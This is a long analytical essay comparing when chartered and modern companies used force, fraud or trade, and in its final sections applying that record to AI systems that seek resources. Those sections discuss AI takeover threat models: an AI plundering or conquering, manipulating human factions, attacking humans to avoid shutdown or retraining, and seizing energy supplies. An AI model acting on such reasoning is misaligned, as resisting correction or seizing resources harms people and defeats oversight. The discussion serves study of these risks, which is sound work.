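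Many employers ignored the Wagner Act at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. The Jones & Laughlin steel company dismissed ten workers for union activity, then defied the board's ruling on their union's complaint. The Court upheld the Act on 12 April 1937. The Memorial Day shooting in Chicago followed seven weeks later. According to *Workers Disarmed* (2014), the demonstrators believed that the Act gave them the right to form a mass picket line. The police evidently disagreed, and the Act's protections against employers did little to protect the demonstrators from police.

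Strike deaths fell after the late 1930s and stayed low. Lipold and Isaac count an average of about 16 a year between 1877 and 1947, while Fishback reports about 1.9 a year between 1947 and 1962. Governors called out the militia in only three disputes during that later period, so public force declined along with private force, which did not happen in India or the Congo.

Several other explanations are possible. The La Follette Committee had exposed the agencies, and in April 1937 Pinkerton's board resolved to stop spying on unions. Seven states restricted armed guards in 1937 and 1938. The Second World War brought full employment and government pressure for labour peace, and wages rose in the boom that followed. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act limited what unions could do.

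The decline of unions came too late to explain the fall in strike deaths. The Federalist Society's *The Accidental Success of the NLRA* argues that the National Labor Relations Act, or Wagner Act, brought peace by leaving the country with fewer unions. But deaths had already fallen by the early 1950s, when, according to the Cato Institute, union membership peaked at 35% of employment. Large strikes also peaked then, with 470 in one year, so deaths fell before the number of large strikes did.

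Fishback offers some evidence on which kinds of law reduced violence, using records from 23 coal-mining states between 1902 and 1941. Slightly simplified, the estimated equation is:

violence = β₁ × pro-union laws + β₂ × anti-union laws + β₃ × arbitration law + controls + state effects + year effects + error

The violence variable is 1 if anyone died in a soft-coal strike in that state and year, or if the governor called out the militia, and 0 otherwise. The state effects remove permanent differences between states, and the year effects remove anything that affected all states at once. The coefficients therefore show whether violence changed when a state changed its laws.

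Before 1932, violence was about 8 to 13 percentage points less likely where a state offered arbitration or mediation, although strikes were no rarer. Between 1932 and 1937, states with the most pro-union laws were about 31% less likely to have violence than states with none. Anti-union laws were associated with fewer strikes but had no clear relationship with violence. These correlations may not be causal, because states may have passed such laws when their politics were already becoming calmer. The method also cannot measure the effect of the Wagner Act, which applied in every state at once, because it cannot separate that effect from other nationwide changes in the same years.

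Fishback argues that violence rose when nobody knew which rules applied, as after the First World War and between 1932 and 1937, and fell once the rules were settled. The rules were also fairly settled in the late 1920s, when unions were weak and strikes rare, so clear rules can bring peace either by giving workers a way to win or by leaving them little hope of winning.

### Punishment after the event

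A fine or prison sentence comes too late for the victims but may deter the next company, though delay makes this less likely. In the worked example earlier, armed robbery brought 80 before penalties and carried an expected penalty of 90, while fraud brought 55 after its own penalty. Suppose the penalty for robbery comes 20 years later and the company can earn 8% a year on its money. It then needs to set aside only about 19 today to cover the 90, which leaves 61 from robbery and makes it more profitable than fraud again.

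A Colombian court convicted former Chiquita managers 21 years after the company's last payment to the AUC, a paramilitary group, and a French court convicted Lafarge about 12 years after its payments to armed groups in Syria. Appeals can add more years. By then the managers who made the decision have usually left, and a fine falls on shareholders who may have bought in later. Prison sentences for managers avoid this problem because they punish the people who made the decision.

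Penalties have varied widely relative to what companies paid armed groups. Chiquita's $25 million fine was about 15 times what it had paid the AUC. The French court's fine on Lafarge for financing terrorism was a fifth of what the company had paid armed groups, but Lafarge had already agreed to pay about $778 million when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022. Comparing each penalty with the profit the company expected from staying would be more useful, because managers weigh that profit against the risk.

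Many cases bring no penalty, as with the 425 deaths in Aruwimi. There is little direct evidence on how far modern prosecutions deter other companies, partly because a company that decides against paying a militia rarely leaves a public record of that decision. A large and certain penalty within a few years would probably deter many managers. So far, they have faced a small chance of a penalty of unknown size, which may come after they have retired.

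### Means, price and transfer

Some restraints took away a company's armed men, some made force less profitable, and some gave a government the company's power to use force.

| Restraint | Effect on company force | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| India Acts of 1773 and 1784 | Raised the price for corrupt officials but left the army | More conquest, under ministers' supervision |
| End of company rule, 1858 | Removed the company's means and transferred them to the state | Violence by the Crown's forces |
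| Congo gun ban, 1906 | Should have removed the means, but enforcement was poor | Company agents still used armed men |
| Belgian takeover, 1908 | Transferred much of the force to the state | State massacres in 1910 |
| Anti-Pinkerton Act, 1893 | None on private employers | More than 270 agencies still in business in 1914 |
| Wagner Act, enforced from 1937 | Reduced what employers could gain from force | A lasting fall in strike deaths |
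| Later fines and prison sentences | Add a distant and uncertain price | Unknown |

Taking away a company's weapons protects people only if the new owner has less reason to use them. The British and Belgian governments still wanted revenue and obedience from the people the companies had ruled, so they had many of the same reasons for violence.

Forcing people to collect rubber also became less profitable as the Congo's vines ran out, although nobody intended this as a restraint. The loss of the vines probably did as much as any decree to end forced rubber collection in Aruwimi, but it did not protect people from forced labour in a more profitable business.

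The Wagner Act has the best record of these restraints, though its success was partly due to the war and the boom. One likely reason is that workers could start enforcement through their union. The dismissed steelworkers' union could complain directly to the board and force the company to answer. Villagers in Aruwimi could complain only to officials who might order the next attack, and the arrests of 1912 followed complaints from British consuls.

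## Does weak enforcement explain it? Comparing companies that used force with those that did not

Abir, Chiquita and the mine owners of southern Colorado all operated in places where nobody was likely to punish them. But histories of company violence have a selection problem, because they leave out the many peaceful companies that also operate in such places. These cases therefore do not prove that weak enforcement made the companies violent.

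In a hypothetical group of 1,000 mining companies, 900 operate in countries with weak courts and 100 in countries with strong ones. If nine companies in the first group and one in the second use violence, 90% of the violent companies are in countries with weak courts, but the rate of violence is 1% in both groups. If 45 companies in the first group used violence instead of nine, the rate there would be 5%, five times the rate in the second group. Even then, 95% of the companies in the first group would be peaceful, and something other than weak courts would have to explain why.

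### Ruggie's 65 allegations

In 2005 the United Nations appointed John Ruggie to study business and human rights. His *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2006) surveyed 65 abuses that campaign groups had recently attributed to companies. The abuses took place in 27 countries, 25 of which scored below the world average on a World Bank index of the rule of law. Nearly two thirds of the countries were at war or had recently been at war.

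If the allegations had been spread across countries at random, only about half of the 27 would be expected to be below average. But two thirds of the allegations concerned oil, gas and mining companies, which have to go where the deposits are. The survey did not compare the 27 with all the countries where such companies work, which would be a better comparison. The report says there are about 70,000 transnational firms, so the allegations concern a tiny fraction of them.

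Ruggie warned that campaigners had probably picked the worst cases for the survey, or companies they were already targeting. If they look for abuses mainly in poor countries at war, the survey exaggerates the importance of weak law. It could also understate it, since victims in the most lawless places may be unable to reach a campaigner. EarthRights International, a group that campaigns on corporate abuses, objected to Ruggie's emphasis on badly governed countries and argued that company abuses are not "a geographic or purely governance issue".

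### Allegations across Latin America

The Corporations and Human Rights Database is much larger, with more than 1,300 allegations from 2000 to 2014 that Olsen and her students compiled (Olsen, 2023). Only some concern violence. *Allegations of Corporate Human Rights Abuse in Latin America, 2000-2014* lists the other types as labour, health, the environment, and development and poverty.

Olsen and Bernal-Bermúdez (2022), in *Uncovering Economic Complicity*, used the database to find out how often governments took part. In 150 (12%) of the 1,227 allegations, the state itself had allegedly committed the abuse, for example when police attacked protesters. In another 231 (19%), it had allegedly assisted the company. Together these make up nearly a third of the allegations. However, the study counts a failure to respond to complaints as assistance, so it does not distinguish officials who were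 unwilling to act from those who were unable to.

In the study, governments took part in fewer abuses in countries where the rule of law was stronger. Within the same country, however, changes in the rule of law from year to year had no clear relationship with abuses. Some other difference between the countries may explain the first result. The rule of law may also have changed too little in 15 years for the second comparison to detect a relationship.

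The result for minerals was clearer. Governments committed more abuses in years when mining profits made up more of the national economy. They also committed more when unions reported the abuses, but this may be partly because unions are especially likely to report police attacks on their own members.

Olsen and Bernal-Bermúdez think that missing reports are a bigger problem than false ones. The organisation that collected the reports checks them before publishing, and people who expose abuses risk being murdered. If the fear of reporting abuses is greatest where the law is weakest, the database understates how much the law matters. The analysis also leaves out abuses by paramilitaries, so it would miss a case like Chiquita's. Like Ruggie's survey, it includes only companies that someone accused.

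### Mines, prices and conflict

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine!*, avoid part of the selection problem by including places where nothing happened. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded whether each square had a mine and whether it had any conflict in each year from 1997 to 2010. They then asked whether conflict became more likely near a mine when the world price of its main mineral rose. Slightly simplified, the equation is:

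conflict = β × (mine × log of mineral price) + square effects + country-year effects + error

Conflict is 1 if the square had any conflict that year and 0 otherwise. As in Fishback's equation for coal strikes, the fixed effects remove permanent differences between places and anything that affected a whole country in a given year. A riot at one African mine rarely moves the world price of gold, so price changes are probably causing the conflict rather than the reverse.

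A typical large rise in prices (one standard deviation) increased the yearly chance of conflict in a mining square from 16.9% to 22.5%. The result depended on who owned the mines. These are the increases that the estimates imply when the price doubles:

| Owner of the mines | Rise in the yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| All owners | 5 percentage points |
| Foreign companies without colonial ties to the country | 10 points |
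| Foreign companies from the former colonial power | 1.5 points |
| Domestic private companies | 2 points |
| The country's own government | 2 points |

Only the first two figures are clearly different from zero. Berman and colleagues suggest that companies with old connections get better protection from the national army, or that outsiders are more willing to pay rebels. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

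Prices had about the same effect in countries with stronger and weaker rule of law. This is only weak evidence against the enforcement explanation. The margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate effect, and the estimate controls for corruption and government effectiveness, which tend to go together with the rule of law. The comparison covers only African countries, so it is mostly between countries with weak courts and countries with even weaker ones. Some evidence suggests that prices mattered less where governments controlled corruption better.

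Mines whose owners belonged to an industry body that promotes responsible conduct also had less conflict when prices rose. But the areas around these mines were already about half as likely to have conflict before the body existed, so responsible companies may simply have chosen safer places.

Much of the conflict data comes from news reports, which cover some regions better than others. This matters little when a study compares each place with itself, unless journalists pay more attention to mining areas when prices are high. A more serious limitation is that the study counts all conflict near mines, including protests and battles between rebels and the army. It supports the prediction that people fight more over a more valuable prize, but cannot show how often companies started or paid for the fighting.

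### The Hudson's Bay Company

None of these datasets compares companies with similar legal powers, but the historical record allows one such comparison. In 1670 King Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company to trade in furs. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company*, the charter made it "absolute lords and proprietors" of all the land that drained into Hudson Bay, with authority to make and enforce laws there. The Maclean's article *How the Hudson's Bay Company shaped Canada's history and its borders* puts this territory, known as Rupert's Land, at about 40% of present-day Canada.

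The company nevertheless conquered very little, and for most of its history it bought furs from Cree and other Indigenous hunters. It did fight the French for its trading posts, and in 1755 its men hanged three Cree for killing employees. In 1828, on the Pacific coast, a company expedition killed more than 20 Clallam people after five employees were killed. These reprisals were brutal, but the company did not regularly use force to get furs.

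One explanation is that the company depended on the hunters. They knew where the animals were, carried guns and were spread over an enormous area, and for about a century they brought most of the furs to the company's posts. A trader who robbed them would have received no furs the next summer. In the worked example, robbery brought in 80 once, while honest trade brought in 40 each season, so trade would have brought in more by the third season.

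Skill did not protect hunters from coercion when a company could reach their families. In the eighteenth century, Russian fur traders in the Aleutian Islands took hostages to make Aleut men hunt sea otters, and the Russian-American Company later conscripted hunters. Ships could easily find the island villages, and the Aleuts had few places to flee to and hardly any other buyers. The Cree were much harder to coerce because they could move camp.

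A second explanation is that conquering Rupert's Land would have brought in little revenue. Bengal's taxes paid for the English company's army, but Rupert's Land had a small, mobile population and almost nothing to tax, so an army there would only have cost money. This is a good reason not to conquer the country but a weaker reason not to coerce hunters, because the Congo companies found no tax system either and created one that collected labour.

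Competition also protected the hunters, who could sell to the French and later to traders from Montreal, chiefly the North West Company. That company's merger with the Hudson's Bay Company in 1821 provides a rough test. If competition had been the hunters' only protection, the merged company should have started to coerce them. It did become harsher. George Simpson, who ran its northern trade, wrote in 1822 that Indigenous people must be ruled "with a rod of iron", but he meant to do this by making them depend on the company's goods. The company did not introduce hostage houses or quotas like those used to collect rubber, which suggests that the hunters' ability to stay away still helped protect them.

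### Violence at Red River

Competition between the two companies was much more dangerous for their own people. Lord Selkirk, a shareholder in the Hudson's Bay Company, founded a farming colony at Red River, near present-day Winnipeg. It lay on the North West Company's supply route, and in 1814 its governor banned the export of pemmican, the preserved meat that fed the rival's canoe crews. The North West Company and its allies attacked the colony. In June 1816 a party made up largely of Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, killed the governor at the time, Robert Semple, and about 20 of his men. The Métis had their own reasons to fight, because the colony threatened their trade and land.

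Enforcement was almost absent in the fur-trade territories. A British law of 1803 gave courts in Canada power over crimes there, but those courts were more than a thousand kilometres away. *The Making of a Company Colony* (Bradford and Connors, 2020) describes how the Hudson's Bay Company appealed to the British government. Lord Bathurst, the colonial secretary, left the matter to officials and courts in Canada, and would not even express displeasure that they had sent the settlers no help. His office said it did not want to prejudice the court cases. But the government also had little reason to help the company, since its rival was already running a healthy British fur trade that kept the Americans out.

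In January 1815 Selkirk urged the company to form a "small military corps". He believed the charter allowed this, and said the company had held back because the public would resent a private army enforcing an "odious & illegal monopoly". Selkirk was arguing for an army, so he had a motive to present the earlier restraint as merely political. But the company had reason to be careful. Bradford and Connors report that in 1803 its lawyers said its trade monopoly was open to dispute, and that it avoided a court case that might have exposed the weakness. A distant government can therefore restrain a company without sending police, if the company has a privilege the government could take away.

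The directors did not raise Selkirk's corps at that time. In 1816 Selkirk hired about a hundred discharged soldiers himself and seized the North West Company's main inland base. The fighting ended only when the two companies merged, which left neither with a rival to attack.

### Setting the cases side by side

The table compares ten situations. Immovable assets are things the company cannot take with it, such as a mine or a plantation. Large rents are profits well above what it could earn elsewhere. Force is cheap when the company already has the men or somebody else pays for them. Agents have short horizons when the people making decisions there expect to leave soon.

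| Case | Enforcement | Immovable assets | Large rents | Cheap force | Victims unable to resist, leave or be heard | Agents with short horizons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch company on Banda, 1621 | Delegated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Conquest |
| English company in Bengal, 1757–1772 | Delegated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Conquest, forced tax collection |
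| Abir, 1892–1906 | Delegated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hostages and killings |
| American mine owners in violent strikes | Partisan | Yes | Varied | Often | Partly | Unclear | Armed strikebreaking |
| Chiquita in Urabá | Absent or partisan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Payments to armed groups |
| Lafarge in Syria | Absent | Yes | Hoped for | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Payments to armed groups |
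| North West Company at Red River | Nearly absent | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Attacks on a colony |
| English company under the Mughals, 1690–1740 | Delegated, but the emperor could punish | Few | Some | No | No | Yes | Mostly trade |
| Hudson's Bay Company and its hunters | Delegated | Few | Some | No | No | Some | Mostly trade |
| Wells Fargo | Working | Few | Some | No | No | Yes | Fake accounts |

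In all seven violent cases, nobody was both able and willing to punish the company. But the Hudson's Bay Company faced similarly weak enforcement in its dealings with its hunters, and it mostly traded. Lafarge stayed in Syria after other French companies left in 2012, although they all faced the same war. Weak enforcement therefore looks close to necessary for sustained violence, but not sufficient.

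Immovable assets and ease of using force fit the results best. In every violent case the company wanted something immovable, such as nutmeg groves, taxable land or a mine, while the other three cases involved few such assets. But many peaceful companies also own mines and plantations, so immovable assets are not enough to cause violence. Force was easy to use, at least often, in every violent case, but not in the other three. This is partly because enforcement affects how easily a company can use force. Force was hard for the English company to use in 1690 because the Mughal emperor could defeat it, and easy for American employers because governors sent troops. Short horizons fit less well, since Wells Fargo's staff also cared about the next sales target. They may better explain how badly a company treats people once it uses force.

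These entries are rough judgements made with the results already known, which makes it easy to find conditions that fit. Six conditions, each present or absent, form 64 combinations, so ten cases cannot separate their effects. Most of the ten are also famous for their violence, so the selection problem applies here too. The comparison is most useful for ruling out simple claims, such as that a wish for profit or a lack of police is enough to make a company use force.

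### Empire, race, war and danger

Imperial rivalry gave companies a reason to arm. The Dutch company conquered Banda partly to keep English buyers out, and the guns it had bought to fight Europeans could also be used against islanders. But in Rupert's Land, French competition gave hunters someone else to sell to. Rivalry seems most dangerous for local people when a company can shut out its rival by controlling the people who produce the goods.

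Racial ideology is harder to test because none of the datasets measures belief. It cannot explain every case, since the Hudson's Bay Company's traders shared many of the prejudices of their time and still paid for furs, and most of the strikers killed at Homestead were white. But racism probably made some managers more willing to order violence, and it affected whose complaints counted. Local officials in the American South could hide the killing of Black workers, and Leopold's officials could ignore African witnesses until foreign missionaries and consuls repeated their accounts. When courts disregard victims because of their race, enforcement is weak for those victims even though it is strong for everyone else, so some of the apparent effect of weak enforcement may be an effect of racism.

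Civil war explains the modern cases better than the older ones. It weakens the police and produces armed groups that a company can pay. Those payments can also make the war worse. Berman and colleagues estimate that when a rebel group captures a mining area, its later fighting roughly triples. They also report an accusation that a Chinese company, Kun Hou Mining, gave militias in eastern Congo money and AK-47 rifles between 2013 and 2015 to get access to gold, while local officials covered it up. If this is true, weak enforcement was a cause of the company's conduct and also partly a result of it.

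Danger to staff can explain guards, reprisals and some payments to armed groups. Guerrillas kidnapped people in Urabá, and islanders on Banda killed Verhoef and his men. If danger were the main cause, a company's violence should rise and fall with attacks on its people. The Hudson's Bay Company's reprisals roughly fit that pattern, since they came after killings of employees. On the Mpoko, cartridge use tracked rubber deliveries, so self-defence is not a believable explanation there.

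### Did fraud come before force?

A company might be expected to start by cheating and turn to violence when cheating stops working, since force is expensive and people eventually stop falling for fraud. The clearest example is Bengal, where the English company's employees abused its customs exemption, which led to the war with Mir Qasim. The Congo also partly fits. In the 1880s Leopold's agents had hundreds of chiefs sign treaties that few of them could have understood, and the armed rubber collection came later. But the rubber companies themselves used force almost from the start.

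Elsewhere the order was different. The Dutch company was using force on Banda only seven years after its founding. American detective agencies sold spies and armed guards at the same time, often to the same employer. The Hudson's Bay Company's traders gave hunters short measure for generations, but this never became a system of forced hunting. The traders could cheat only a little, because the hunters kept coming back and knew what the goods should weigh.

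In several cases, companies and officials mainly deceived people who might have stopped the violence, rather than the villagers under attack. Chiquita coded its payment records, and Lund's officers in Aruwimi filed incomplete reports. Such deception usually accompanies or follows violence. It matters most where there is some enforcement, because a company with nobody to fear has little reason to hide what it does.

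These examples suggest that companies often used fraud and force together, and that moving from one to the other was only one of several patterns. They cannot show how often each pattern occurred. The Latin American database has no category for fraud, and the study of African mines does not measure it. A test would have to follow many companies from their founding and record both fraud and force, including companies that committed fraud for decades but never used force.

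## The argument from companies to acquisitive AI

An acquisitive AI is an AI system that seeks money, computing power or other resources as a means to its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis gives some reason to expect such systems, but it leaves open whether they would buy the resources or take them. Companies have faced the same choice for four centuries, and their record suggests an argument by analogy:

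1. Companies that wanted resources mostly got them by trade, and sometimes by fraud.
2. Some companies used force, mostly where force was cheap and nobody punished it.
3. The companies behaved differently mainly because their incentives differed.
4. An acquisitive AI facing similar incentives would respond to them in much the same way.
5. Therefore, an acquisitive AI would mostly trade, but would use force where force was cheap and unpunished.

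The argument applies to any AI system that compares what it can gain from trade, fraud and force, even if the system differs from companies in most other respects.

Most companies do business without violence, but most also operate where the police would respond to an attack. Companies in lawless places are a better comparison for an AI that nobody could punish, but nobody knows what share of those companies have used force.

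The claim that companies use force when it is easy and goes unpunished fits the ten cases in the previous section. The Hudson's Bay Company, whose hunters were hard to coerce, shows that a lack of punishment is not enough to make a company use force.

Showing that incentives explain the difference is harder, because managers' scruples and racism also played a part that nobody can measure. If scruples kept some companies peaceful in lawless places, an AI without scruples would be more violent than a company with the same incentives. An AI whose developers had successfully trained it to avoid violence would be less violent. The company record is therefore evidence about when AI violence becomes more likely, but not about how often it would happen.

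Thompson argues that an AI would respond to incentives because thrift is useful for almost any goal. An AI that steals when buying would be cheaper has less left for its goals, so even an AI with very strange goals has a reason to avoid wasteful theft. This holds only if the AI judges its chances well. Josiah Child wrongly expected a show of force to work against the Mughals in 1686, and an AI could make the same kind of mistake.

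### Thompson's four situations

Thompson imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson then takes away the humans' protections one at a time.

In the mildest case, a government can still punish the AI, for instance with a fine or a limit on its electricity or computing power. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and the humans decide whether to punish a theft. They punish it only if punishment would cost them less than the theft. If punishment would cost them 30, they will punish a theft that costs them 50 but not one that costs them 10. An AI that foresees this buys the zinc in the first case and steals it in the second. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. Real governments sometimes punish small thefts at a loss to deter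 later ones, but this version of the model has only one theft.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only part of the zinc. This protects people only if they can leave and have somewhere better to go. The Dutch company responded to English competition on Banda by cutting the islanders off from English buyers. Rival AIs could likewise stop people from leaving, or they could all take the same large share.

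In the third case, one AI controls everyone and nobody can leave. It can plunder people, after which they have little reason to produce, or tax them lightly enough that they keep working. This is Olson's stationary bandit again. Thompson finds that the AI will tax people if:

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here δ is the AI's patience, meaning the value it puts on a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain now. S is what it gets by plundering this year, T is the yearly tax, and s is what it gets each year after plundering. The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up this year by taxing, and the bottom is how far its income falls after plunder. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the threshold is 60 divided by 90, or two thirds. The table adds up all future gains for three levels of patience:

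| Patience (δ) | Total value of taxing | Total value of plunder | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 80 | 110 | Plunder |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | Equal |
| 9/10 | 400 | 190 | Tax |

Thompson expects a powerful AI to pass this test easily, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

In the last case, the AI meets the humans only once and has no future income to protect. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay the humans in advance and wait for delivery. It will do this if it is patient enough. If trade is worth 40 to it and ignoring the humans is worth 20, it must value the later delivery at at least half its immediate worth. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, and they live at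 subsistence level.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

### Where plunder paid anyway

Some of the companies plundered people even though they seemed to have good reasons for restraint. In Bengal, the English company meant to stay, but it kept collecting taxes through a famine while its officials were making fortunes to take home. Thompson's AI is a single decision-maker, so it has no officials with shorter horizons than its own. A real AI system might still have a short horizon. If its owner has an even chance of replacing it each year, and it does not expect its successor to share its goals, it should value a gain next year at most half as much as the same gain this year. In the example above, it would choose plunder. This matters mainly for AI systems that humans can still replace, because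 an all-powerful one would have to fear only its rivals.

The Congo raises two other difficulties. The formula uses the same tax every year, but when future income will shrink anyway, as with Abir's rubber, even a patient ruler gains less from restraint. Thompson's last case also depends on people being able to refuse to produce. Thompson argues that an AI cannot steal what does not yet exist, but Abir's guards held hostages until the men went out and collected the rubber.

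Thompson argues that a patient AI that kept slaves would feed and educate them, and would avoid torturing them if torture reduced their output. Abir took hostages and whipped people because doing so increased deliveries, at least for a while.

The most serious problem is Thompson's assumption that plunder lowers the AI's later income because its victims stop producing. On Banda, the Dutch company killed or drove out most of the islanders and brought in slaves to pick the nutmeg. If an AI could similarly replace people with machines, so that it got 50 a year after plunder instead of 10, the threshold would become 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. Patience cannot exceed 1 as long as the AI prefers a gain now to the same gain later, so plunder would be better however patient the AI was.

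### Lawful wealth or conquest

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a more general case for peace in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Barnett argues that a highly skilled AI could earn high wages and buy what it wants, whereas taking over the world by violence would destroy wealth and might fail. He also argues that an AI relies on stable laws for its own plans, and that large-scale theft would weaken those laws. People rarely attack one another just because their values differ, and Barnett sees no reason why AI systems must be different.

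Critics reply by citing the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could often buy large areas of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, but in many cases they took it by force. Trade may have been harder for them than it would be for an AI that shares a language and a legal system with humans. But Andrew Carnegie's steel company sent armed men to Homestead even though it shared a legal system with its workers there.

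*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that conquest does not require great strength. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three found allies among local people who were already in conflict with one another. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local warriors.

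Kokotajlo was not a historian and wrote the essay as a blog post. After critics pointed to the effects of smallpox in the Americas, Kokotajlo limited the claim to times of chaos, then withdrew that limit after reading three history books. Disease cannot explain the Portuguese victories, although the Portuguese won ports rather than whole empires. The examples show that a small force can sometimes win by directing other people's armies, as Robert Clive did at Plassey. An AI might do the same by advising one human faction against another. But the examples do not show that conquest usually pays better than trade, because Kokotajlo chose them for their success.

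Peace can also be better than war for both sides and still leave one of them poor. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war between humans and an AI would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% of the original total from war, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning is 90%, it expects 72% from war and the humans expect 8%. A peaceful deal could then leave the humans with as little as 8%.

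Mohseni (2026) builds a theory on this point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. The Bandanese agreed to a Dutch fort in 1609 because they feared an attack, and they would have been better off if Verhoef's fleet had never come. Even if Barnett is right that AI systems would prefer agreements to war, people could still lose most of what they have.

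Carlsmith offers a way to compare these arguments. He imagines an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of success and would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her current life, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Barnett's case depends mostly on the AI having a good life within the law and facing a substantial risk of failure.

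According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for an AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that several of these factors hardly matter. It would be almost certain to succeed, so it would not need to fear failure. It would also have so many ways to take over that it could probably find one that did not violate its scruples. It would then need only a slight preference for ruling the world over its best lawful option. None of the companies was in that position for long. Even the English company in Bengal faced armed Indian rivals and a Parliament that could end its charter.

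### Giving AI systems enforceable rights

Salib and Goldstein start from a situation in which each side fears the other. An AI company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has good reason to prevent this. They model both sides' choices with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
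| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Shutting the AI down counts as an attack by humans. Each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose.

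Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A treaty in which humans and AI promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if either side broke it, no court would survive to enforce it. But courts can enforce a small contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack.

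This calculation leaves out impatience. If each trade counts for slightly less than the one before, the total can never pass a certain limit, however many trades follow, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that impatience would generally just mean more trades are necessary. For the limit to exceed 5,000, each trade must be worth more than 99.94% of the previous one. An AI that trades thousands of times a day could easily meet this condition, but one that trades once a year would need extraordinary patience.

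Even if AIs have rights, humans and AIs will each attack if they expect the other to. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes how trust can break down once an AI would lose nothing by fighting. Humans who know this have a strong reason to shut it down first, and conflict becomes the only stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein hope that rights would make peace valuable enough to prevent this and would signal that humans intend to keep the peace.

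They point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which also pursue goals of their own. But the Dutch East India Company had such rights too, and it used its contracts as a reason for war against the Banda islanders, who had no independent court to turn to. Rights for AI systems might remove one motive for violence, the fear of deletion, but the Dutch attacked Banda for gain. Such rights would do little to prevent that kind of violence unless people could also enforce their own rights against the AI.

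Salib and Goldstein would partly address this by making an AI's rights conditional on good behaviour. An AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous could lose its property and contracts. Fear of losing its legally doubtful monopoly gave the Hudson's Bay Company a similar reason for caution. The threat of losing rights works only on an AI that still needs the courts. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

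### Soldiers, clerks and living workers

Companies needed people to carry out their violence, and those people could refuse. This restrained the companies less than it might have, because they could pick more willing people, as the Dutch directors did when they replaced Laurens Reael and as Abir did when it recruited its sentries. Still, employees wanted pay, sometimes mutinied, talked to investigators, and kept records that others later used against the companies.

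An AI that controlled weapons directly would not depend on human soldiers or clerks. But until machines can do all the physical work, it would have to hire, persuade or deceive people, and some of them might refuse or report it.

Among a hundred human guards, a few may refuse an order that the rest obey, but a hundred copies of one AI system will tend to make the same decision in the same situation. If developers have trained the system well, every copy may refuse, but a flaw in the training may affect every copy. Copies could also outnumber humans very quickly, which is why Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce.

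Mohseni adds that AI systems may differ in how much they keep for themselves, and those that keep more may spread faster. In Mohseni's model, systems that care about humans survive only if someone reliably penalises the selfish ones, for example by retiring them or taking away their customers. Without penalties, even a population that started out well-behaved could get worse.

Most of the companies also needed living workers, customers or taxpayers, though not always the ones already there. An AI that could do every job better than humans might still need them because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant for $300 because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI with too few computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even though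 it could do the work better.

The arrangement breaks down if people use up a resource the AI is short of. Humans do not need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Mohseni estimates how much leverage humans would need. Suppose AI makes resources so productive that people could live as well on a quarter of them as they once did on all of them. An AI that does not care about humans will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if it would lose more than a quarter of its maximum output by refusing. The loss could come from doing without human help, from damage humans inflict, or both. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, but the AI may continue to depend on humans if new kinds of work for them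 keep appearing.

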